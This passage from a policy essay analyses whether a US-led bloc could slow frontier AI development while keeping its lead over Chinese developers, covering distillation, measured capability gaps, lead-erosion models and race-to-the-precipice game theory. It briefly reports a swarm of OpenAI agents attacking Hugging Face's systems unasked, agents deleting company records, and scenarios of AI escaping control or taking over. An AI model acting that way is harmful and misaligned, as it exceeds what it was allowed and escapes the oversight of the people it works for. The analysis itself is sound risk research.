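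This dispute matters more for small groups than for China's leading companies. Moonshot already trains with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so it can benefit from methods that only pay off at large scale, and it has enough chips to run tests that need more than eight. Someone with only a few chips can't do either. If large scale matters as much as the Transformer experiments suggest, clusters too small to find are less dangerous than a simple tenfold rate implies, but DeepSeek and Moonshot are no less capable.

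The estimates of how fast algorithms improve all come from years in which developers kept enlarging their training runs. If a worldwide cap prevented that, methods whose benefits grow with scale would stop yielding new gains. Better data could still reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, but that requirement might fall much more slowly than tenfold a year, which would let the cap last longer.

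### Distillation and other copying

Distillation can save a developer a lot of compute. In an early example, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities at 3% of the training cost. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation helps developers catch up with existing models but can't by itself advance the frontier.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for current models several-fold, but probably not tenfold, if the copy has to perform well across many subjects. The savings on a single subject can be much larger. Very small copies perform much worse than the original. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which scored 80% on a mathematics competition, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

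Distillation requires little text. About 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) can be enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. But a model that must carry out long tasks also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, so a developer copying another's model still has to build the training tasks and pay for the compute.

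If distillation cuts the compute needed to match the leader by a factor of five, a follower with 1/25 of the leader's compute has only another factor of five to make up. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed tenfold a year, that takes about eight months, compared with 1.4 years without distillation. This probably overstates the benefit of distillation, because some estimates of the yearly rate already include distilled models.

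Research findings also spread when developers publish papers and researchers change jobs, and rivals can sometimes work out from a product how it was built. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months despite limited public information. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first reasoning model, several developers had released their own, including DeepSeek with R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much.

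Leading developers have responded by publishing less. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Even a follower that learned a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. American developers can also read DeepSeek's papers and adopt its methods.

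An open-weight release gives away the result of an entire training run, and the developer can't withdraw it. Chinese companies now make most of the strongest open-weight models, so American releases probably do little for the best Chinese developers. These releases mainly help people elsewhere who could never have trained such a model.

Theft can give the thief a model that its developer may have decided not to release. Pilz and colleagues consider competitors, governments and major terrorist groups capable of attempting it. A stolen model would close the gap immediately, however few chips the thief had used for training. The thief would still need chips to run the model and wouldn't necessarily know how to train its successor, but could use it for research and to help train other models.

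### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. The Chinese defence concerns whether the practice is legitimate, which leaves open how much Chinese models' performance depends on it.

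Observers disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports that analysts don't consider it the only explanation. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese papers as genuine. Anthropic gives more weight to distillation, but it also credits Chinese developers' talent.

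Moonshot's Kimi K3 offers some indirect evidence, because its abilities are uneven. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests that Moonshot chose. In July, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined its ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 tasks, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

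The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. That would make sense if American models usually refuse to help with attacks, since their outputs would contain few examples to learn from. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into this area. K3's weakness is only relative, since it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

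### How many months behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap in 2026 run from about six weeks to eight months, largely because they use different tests.

| Measurement | Model | Gap behind US frontier | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 16 benchmarks, some of them not public |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average | ECI |
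| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | ECI, preliminary score |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Artificial Analysis index |

CAISI (2026) gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). It fits these values to all the results, then finds when an American model first reached the capability of a given Chinese model. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was eight months old.

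In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched models only two months old. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 most on tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. On programming tasks that CAISI had kept private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, while on public mathematics problems they scored 97% and 100%. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but CAISI chose its tests before seeing any scores and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results as a check. I therefore give CAISI's results more weight than DeepSeek's.

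scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analyst's article, shows how much the choice of index matters. The Artificial Analysis index gives heavy weight to everyday programming and office tasks, and puts Kimi K3 about six weeks behind. On the ECI, which gives more credit for success on hard tests, K3 has a preliminary score of 155.5 and falls between two OpenAI models from February and March. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models is not strictly a measure of China, but most of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that gap at three months in October 2025, so it had grown slightly by May. Over a longer period, Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* gives an average since 2023.

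The press has reported other figures. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report from September. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3%, a record low. That is a difference in scores, which doesn't convert into months, because 3% may represent a year of progress near the top of an easy test.

All these gaps measure the time since an American model first did as well as the Chinese one does now. They are smallest on the day a Chinese model comes out and grow until the next one. K3 was 5.3 months behind at its release in July and more than seven months behind by mid-September, when Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. The gap is longer when measured as the time a Chinese model will take to match a current American one. scaling01 projected that a Chinese model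 would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview between 8.6 and 11 months after its April 2026 release.

Release dates understate the American lead, because companies use their models internally first. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about six weeks before its announcement. The lead also varies by subject. In May, Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this estimate with the release of K3 ten weeks later, as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. Government tests of K3 a week after its release fit Amodei's estimate better than they fit the suggestion that the lead had shrunk so fast.

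The compute figures imply a gap of roughly this size. If both sides enlarge their training runs fivefold a year and share the same methods, the gap in years is ln R ÷ ln(5g), where R is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's and g is the factor by which algorithms become more efficient each year. This estimate uses R = 10 because Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. With g between 3 and 10, the gap is 7 to 10 months. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs to a fifth, R falls to 2 and the gap to two or three months. Most measured gaps lie between these two results, which suggests that distillation helps but saves less than fivefold overall. The inputs are too rough to support a more precise conclusion.

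The same calculation implies that Chinese developers would fall further behind if they could no longer distil other developers' models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts a similar lag of up to nine months, though that forecast also reflects tighter chip controls.

### Copying when the leader slows down

A follower that advances by copying depends on the leader's pace. Suppose it matches each American model six months after release. If American developers stop releasing better models, the follower can keep improving for about six months, until it matches the last one and has no stronger model to copy. A follower that advances through its own research keeps improving past that point and eventually takes the lead.

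Chinese developers copy American models through distillation, which probably cuts the compute they need several-fold, but they also design their own methods and train their own large models. Without American models to copy, they would progress more slowly, but they could still enlarge their training runs with methods they already know. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle consistent with this, in which a leading developer pulls ahead with an advance, such as reasoning models, and the others then work out how it did so and close the gap. Without new advances to copy, followers would finish the current cycle, and then their speed would depend on their own discoveries.

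Withholding a model affects followers sooner than slowing development does, because they immediately lose access to its outputs for training. Developers can restrict their best models to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or detect and block accounts that appear to be distilling. Such defences may already have contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5. Even when a model is withheld, rivals may still benefit from learning that something is possible and roughly how it works.

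Mythos Preview might have shown how much Chinese developers depend on access to American models, but in June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which scores almost as well. If a Chinese model reaches that level in early 2027, its developer may have trained it on Fable's outputs. A clearer test would be whether a Chinese developer reproduces, as soon as expected, a capability that American developers have kept entirely to themselves.

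Under a speed limit, the models American companies sell during the slowdown matter as well as the ones they build. A developer that copies models can catch up with the best one on public sale, but it can reduce any lead the bloc holds in unreleased models only through its own research, leaks or theft.

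## How long the bloc could slow down before losing its lead

If the best American model is eight months ahead of the best Chinese one, American developers can spend some of those months on testing and safety research and still have the better model. This is the best argument for a regime that leaves China out. It holds even with developers outside the regime, as long as they stay behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of it in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He warned that a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution, so every month of lead would matter for safety. The strength of the argument depends on how much of the lead each kind of rule uses up.

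### What light rules cost

Scott Alexander's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) estimated the cost of the lightest rules. The main bills of that year, such as California's SB 53, asked the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. Alexander guessed from the budgets of two non-profits that run similar tests that testing would cost a company like OpenAI about $25 million. Training GPT-6 would probably cost at least a thousand times as much. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If the United States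 has ten times China's compute and its training costs rise by 2%, it can still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China can.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. The lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so a fall in the ratio from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by three to six days.

Alexander also considers what would happen if the estimate were ten times too low and ten such rules accumulated. Ten successive increases of 10% would multiply the cost by 2.6, leaving a 3.9-fold advantage and shortening the lead by 5 to 10 months. Selling China advanced chips could shorten it more. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such sales would reduce the advantage to about twofold, which by the same conversion would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months.

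This calculation treats a safety rule as an expense, so it doesn't cover speed limits or halts, which delay developers no matter how much money they have. Alexander accepts that much stricter rules could one day threaten the American lead, especially if they arrive in the 2030s, when China may have solved its chip shortage.

### Anthropic's plan to extend the lead and then use it

Anthropic's paper of May 2026 describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has cracked down on smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Washington has left those gaps open or loosened its controls, and Chinese developers are a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a race this close would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments afraid to restrain them.

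The paper doesn't derive the figure of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study in which tighter controls give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If each year training runs grow fivefold and shared methods improve three- to tenfold, an elevenfold advantage gives a lead of 7 to 11 months, and a 12-month lead requires a 15- to 50-fold advantage. To reach Anthropic's range, American developers would therefore also have to keep their methods secret or get more help with research from their models than Chinese developers get from theirs.

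In September, Amodei proposed using a lead as well as protecting it. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that others can check what it is doing.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
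3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The steps don't have to happen strictly in order, and the plan allows democracies to slow down before China has agreed to anything. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and wants developers to use it for alignment research, which tries to make models do what people intend. Two developments prompted the proposal: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked.

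In the November essay, Amodei put the slowdown at a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, during which the new model can still do safety and security work. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over China seldom exceeds a year.

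Anthropic has interests at stake beyond export controls. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic already follows the rules it wants for the whole industry. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November essay. But postponing a training run has some downside for a company, so self-interest explains at most part of Anthropic's position.

Other critics think the plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that developers will build six more generations of models before they can no longer stop their AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, more than the present lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also finds Anthropic's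 standards badly inadequate, but agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

### How fast a lead runs out

A simple model shows how long a slowdown could last. Let *L* be the lead, measured by how many months the bloc took to make that much progress. The bloc slows to a fraction *p* of its former pace, while the follower advances at a fraction *r* of that same pace. After *t* months, the remaining gap is

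L + pt − rt

It reaches zero after L ÷ (r − p) months. If *r* is no greater than *p*, the follower never catches up.

If the bloc leads by eight months and Chinese developers move at 90% of the bloc's old pace (*r* = 0.9), a bloc that halves its pace loses its lead after 8 ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 20 months. A bloc that stops completely loses it after about nine months. Chinese developers who copy American models might also slow down when the bloc does. If *r* falls to 0.7 while the bloc works at half speed, the lead lasts 40 months. These inputs are illustrative, and the table varies them.

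| Lead | Halt, r = 0.9 | Half speed, r = 0.9 | Half speed, r = 0.7 | Three-quarter speed, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 10 months | 20 months | 27 months |
| 8 months | 9 months | 20 months | 40 months | 53 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | 30 months | 60 months | 80 months |
| 24 months | 27 months | 60 months | 120 months | 160 months |

Only part of this is extra time for safety. In 20 months at half speed, the bloc makes the progress it would otherwise have made in ten, so it gains ten months. In general, it gains *L*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*r* − *p*). If the follower moves as fast as the bloc did before slowing down (*r* = 1), the gain always equals *L*, so an eight-month lead gives eight extra months whether the bloc halts or slows down over several years. If the follower is slower, a gentle slowdown gains somewhat more time than a halt. At *r* = 0.9, the eight-month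 lead gives 9 extra months in a halt, 10 at half speed and 13 at three-quarter speed.

The year or two that Amodei wants is therefore hard to get from the present lead. Gaining even one extra year would require either slowing to 70% of the former pace for more than three years or Chinese developers depending heavily on American models. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic hopes to secure, moving at half speed would yield 15 to 30 extra months.

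A cautious government would also resume full speed before the two sides were level. If it wanted to stay at least three months ahead, it could use only five months of its eight-month lead, and the slowdown at half speed would last about a year instead of 20 months.

### How fast the follower would move

The model's results are all sensitive to *r*. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones since 2023, so *r* must be close to 1 while the bloc runs at full speed, and 0.9 may be generous to the bloc. The newest data point is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, which a reply in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) puts six months behind on Epoch AI's index. Abu Baker argues that the United States could slow down for a month without any agreement with China. On these numbers that is right, since a one-month halt would leave a five-month lead.

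Nobody has observed what *r* would be during a long slowdown, and a government that relied on a low *r* could test that assumption only by slowing down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. On that estimate, *r* would fall to between one third and two thirds. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that slowing American models might slow the whole world without a treaty, but describes the evidence that Chinese progress depends on American models as mostly "a few interesting tweets".

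### When AI speeds up AI research

In the model, each side moves at a constant pace. Anthropic instead expects the side with more compute to pull further ahead as its better models do more of its research. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also predicted that the gap would widen if technical trends continued and export controls took hold. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, however, considers a lasting, decisive lead by either country unlikely, because Chinese developers have followed so closely at much lower cost.

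Both sides could be partly right, because a lead in capability can grow while a lead in time stays the same. Suppose that reaching some level of capability doubles a developer's pace of research, and that the bloc gets there eight months before China. In those eight months the bloc makes what used to be 16 months of progress, so the gap in capability doubles. But once China reaches that level, its pace doubles too, and it can cover the same distance in eight months. The bloc can therefore halt for no longer than before, even though its models are further ahead of China's.

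The bloc loses its lead sooner if it gives up this acceleration and China doesn't. Suppose the bloc reaches the same level, slows to half its former pace, and does not let its models speed up research. China starts eight months behind and moves at 0.9 times the bloc's former pace, so it reaches that level after nearly nine months. By then the bloc is only 4.4 months of progress ahead. China's models then double its pace to 1.8, and it closes the gap in another three and a half months. China catches up after about 12 months instead of 20.

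A shortage of chips would limit this effect, since automated researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland belongs to, modelled a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI researcher as good as the best humans, and found that progress became only 25 times as fast. If that is roughly right, automated research would speed up China less than the bloc, which has more compute. The estimate is for a situation that hasn't occurred yet.

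Theft could end the lead much more abruptly. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that if China stole a superhuman AI researcher, American developers would have no lead left to spend on safety. American companies' security gives some reason to worry. In July, the startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. In the model, a theft sets *L* to zero on the day it happens, so Lifland and colleagues think a slowdown could even lengthen the lead if companies use the time to protect their models before building the ones most worth stealing.

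### Why a large lead in chips gives a small lead in models

Alexander's conversion implies that a tenfold compute advantage should put American models one to two years ahead, but most measured gaps are eight months or less. Copying explains part of the difference. Another reason, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that a single frontier model uses only a fraction of a country's compute. The rest is spread over many companies, experiments and users, and may not show up in a comparison of the two countries' best models.

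China could also concentrate its chips. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China puts 10% of the world's AI compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. If training runs and methods improve at the rates used above, the American lead is one to three months. The bloc could then slow down only briefly before losing its lead, even though it would still own most of the world's chips.

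Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, nevertheless considers compute the main reason the United States could slow down and keep its lead. Parrack puts the US advantage in compute over China at 9 to 1, and a leading American developer's advantage over its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some steps have to wait for others. If both developers have equally good models, 3.5 times the compute may make research only 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of the compute ratio. If speed follows the square root, a developer that cut its research compute to a quarter would keep half its pace. The American developer could match its Chinese counterpart's research with 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

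Parrack's figures also imply that a bloc that had slowed to parity could return to full speed and rebuild an eight-month lead in about 17 months. However, if American research were 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the gap should have been growing by nearly six months a year. It hasn't, probably because Chinese developers copy so much. The bloc can count on rebuilding its lead only if it also makes copying harder.

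Parrack calculates that even if Chinese and American models were equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, for example to defend computer systems against Chinese attacks. The extra copies would help against attacks that more defenders could stop, but not if the danger is that a Chinese developer loses control of a model.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

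No company can use the lead over China to slow down alone, because its nearest rivals are American. If Anthropic stopped development for eight months, OpenAI would pass it before any Chinese developer did. Governments would have to slow all the bloc's frontier developers together.

American politicians have more often cited China as a reason not to regulate. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than adopt European-style rules. It also quotes Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that falling behind on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. A longer lead would weaken this objection, but politicians make it even though the United States is already ahead. According to Parekh, Washington dismissed Amodei's September call as a hoax.

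The US government has shown that it can interrupt leading AI companies' business. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. That action applied to finished models, and no American government has yet required companies to slow the development of new ones.

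The value of the extra time is uncertain too. Lifland and colleagues give an example, with numbers chosen for illustration, in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover and strict risk limits reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Cutting capability research as well, under the best such rule Gan tested, lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest a way to reduce risk without giving up the lead. If safety research needs compute more than it needs time, the bloc can provide much of that compute by slowing service to customers.

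### Which rules fit within a lead

The table applies the erosion model to several rules, again with a lead of eight months. It assumes that a new generation of models normally takes six months and that all capability research stops during a test or wait.

| Rule | Bloc's pace | Parity if r = 0.9 | Parity if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and tests that cost 2% of compute | 0.99 | never | over 60 years |
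| One-month test of each generation | 0.86 | 16 years | 56 months |
| 60-day wait | 0.75 | 53 months | 32 months |
| 90-day wait | 0.67 | 34 months | 24 months |
| 15% limit on capability research | about 0.5 | 20 months | 16 months |
| Halt | 0 | 9 months | 8 months |

The present lead easily allows time for reporting and testing. The bloc could also wait 60 to 90 days per model generation for two years or more before losing its lead. The table overstates how much this would slow the bloc, since people and older models would keep working during the wait. But a fixed wait takes up a larger share of the time as generations get shorter. If AI reduced the normal interval between generations to two months, a 90-day wait would cut the bloc's pace to 0.4 of normal, and it would lose its lead after 13 to 16 months.

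Lifland and colleagues suggest a longer restriction, under which developers could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. If the American lead is eight months, the newest Chinese model is as good as an American model from eight months ago, so American researchers would be working with slightly worse AI than their Chinese rivals. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave the Americans five or six months ahead.

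*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the 15% limit, which would cap the share of its compute that a company may spend on making models more capable. The company in the paper's example spends 64%. If the pace of AI progress is proportional to the square root of that compute, cutting the share to 15% would roughly halve the pace. Larsen and Dean estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They doubt that this is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

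A halt uses up the whole lead in eight or nine months, or about a year if Chinese developers depend on American models as much as Lifland and colleagues think. A permanent cap on training compute eventually uses up any lead, because the bloc's largest runs stop growing while the follower's keep growing. Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown by the United States alone to gain at most about a year, and an international agreement to gain years or even decades.

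Under one proposal, the United States would speed up again if China didn't join and Chinese dominance looked imminent. The United States would have to notice in time, but a Chinese developer that kept its best model for internal use could catch up before anyone in the bloc had tested that model.

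## Whether one uncovered frontier developer undoes the whole regime

The fifth premise is that what remains outside the bloc cannot defeat the regime's purpose. A lead gives the bloc time to take precautions, but a developer outside the regime doesn't have to take any. That developer could defeat the regime's purpose by causing a catastrophe, by overtaking a bloc that has slowed down, or by frightening the bloc's members into abandoning the rules. It could frighten them without building anything dangerous.

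### Total effort and the weakest link

Progress on some international problems depends on the combined effort of all countries, while progress on others depends on the country that does least. Barrett (2007) calls the first kind "aggregate efforts" and the second "weakest links" in *Why Cooperate?*, a book about benefits that reach every country whether or not it pays for them.

Cutting greenhouse gases depends on countries' combined effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, observes that Monaco emits too little for it to matter whether it takes part. Eradicating a disease requires success in every country, because none can safely stop vaccinating while the disease survives anywhere. A single country's failure could have ruined the campaign against smallpox, which, according to Barrett's chapter in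 the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), cost about $100 million and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year.

A regime without China could work well against an aggregate-effort problem and poorly against a weakest-link one. But many AI risks are matters of probability. Eradicating smallpox is all or nothing, whereas safety rules that cover four of five dangerous developers make a catastrophe less likely, even if they can't rule it out.

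### How much an outsider matters to each risk

Loss of control comes closest to a weakest-link problem. A very capable system that escaped its developer and resisted attempts to stop it would endanger every country, whoever built it. If the regime is meant to stop anyone from building such a system, one uncovered developer able to build one cancels the benefit, apart from some delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years.

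An outsider whose models stay below the dangerous level adds little to this risk, but nobody knows where that level is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to cross this range of capability and covers the second half of it in the last three months. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in that second half. If so, an outsider could add little risk for more than a year and then a great deal within a few months.

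Misuse is also a weakest-link problem when a developer publishes its model's weights, as *America First* notes Moonshot has done with Kimi K3. An American test before release can't stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model that would have failed it. The test still delays attackers' access to dangerous capabilities, but only until a developer outside the regime catches up and publishes a model that has them. An outside developer that keeps its weights private does less damage to the regime, because it can still refuse dangerous requests and close accounts.

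Barrett similarly counts defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. Each country gets only part of the benefit of its own prevention and can't rely on anyone else's, so Barrett expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. A bloc that expects dangerous open-weight models from outside has the same incentive.

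Accidents that grow with use, such as an AI agent deleting a company's records, are an aggregate-effort problem. They already happen with today's models, so there is no capability threshold at which the outsider alone determines the outcome. Suppose the outsider's share of use equals China's 14% share of compute, and the regime halves the accident rate of the bloc's models. If all models were equally accident-prone before the regime, accidents worldwide fall by 43%. If the outsider's models were twice as accident-prone as the bloc's, accidents fall by 38%.

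Customers may respond by switching to models that the rules don't cover. Barrett describes the same problem with pollution, where rules in some countries raise costs there and shift dirty production to others. In the example with the more accident-prone outsider, the whole benefit disappears if a third of the bloc's use moves to the outsider's models. If those models are only as accident-prone as the bloc's used to be, switching can't make the world worse off than it was before the rules.

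The last risk is that whoever leads in AI uses it to dominate everyone else. An outsider adds little to this risk while it is well behind, but adds a great deal if it is close to taking the lead at a level of capability that confers decisive military or economic power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the size of the winner's advantage as a number *W* between 0 and 1. A country that loses the race safely still gets 1 − *W*, so second place is tolerable if *W* is small.

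Barrett's categories fit the risk of domination poorly. Anomaly criticises Barrett's book for treating some outcomes as global benefits although people disagree about whether they are good, and countries disagree about who should lead in AI. Washington would see a regime that protects an American lead as reducing the risk of domination, while Beijing may see it as increasing that risk.

### A race against one developer far behind

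*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

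A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best two:

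- If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning is therefore worth less than *s* − Δ to it.
- Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success.
- The second team has no reason to cut its safety if losing is worth at least as much as winning, which is true when *s* is no more than Δ ÷ *e*.

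The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ ÷ *e*, or choose complete safety if Δ is at least *e*. Suppose complete safety would delay a developer by a year. An eight-month lead is then a Δ of 0.67. With maximum enmity, the leader takes two thirds of the possible precautions and has a 33% chance of causing a disaster. If *e* is 0.67 or less, it takes all of them. With a two-month lead and maximum enmity, it takes a sixth of the precautions and has an 83% chance of causing a disaster.

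Extra competitors usually increase the danger, because they tend to narrow the gap between the two most capable teams. When *μ* and *e* both equal 1 and capabilities are public, the average chance of disaster with *n* teams is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), or 67% for two teams and 83% for five. When teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, more competitors can reduce the danger, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win.

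Armstrong and colleagues also find that information about capabilities increases the danger on average. If neither of two teams knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, each chooses safety of 0.5 under the same assumptions, and the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. But a leader that knew it had a large lead, such as a Δ of 0.67, would take more precautions than one that knew nothing.

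The model supports leaving China out if the bloc's developers are closer to one another than to China. Without rules, the leading American developer has to worry about another American company perhaps two months behind. If rules bind all the bloc's developers, the nearest competitor still free to cut corners is eight months behind. In the example above, that change lowers the chance of disaster from 83% to 33%, even though the outsider has made no commitments.

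Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about domestic competition with a different model. In this model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. A shared limit on the compute they use to make models more capable lowers it to 6%. If only one developer restrains itself, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

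*Racing to the Precipice* makes two assumptions that are too favourable to partial coverage. The first is that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a follower's AI does no harm by arriving later. The second is that a team far enough behind sees no point in taking risks to catch up. People may instead take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's previous move. The participants weren't governments or companies, but the result is a reason not to assume that an outsider will become careful once it has fallen behind.

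### How much risk partial coverage removes

Suppose instead that every developer eventually builds a dangerous system, whether or not it wins. The bloc has four developers, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one outsider also has a 10% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A regime that reduces the risk to 2% for each of the bloc's developers, but leaves the outsider at 10%, gives

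1 − (0.98⁴ × 0.9) ≈ 17%

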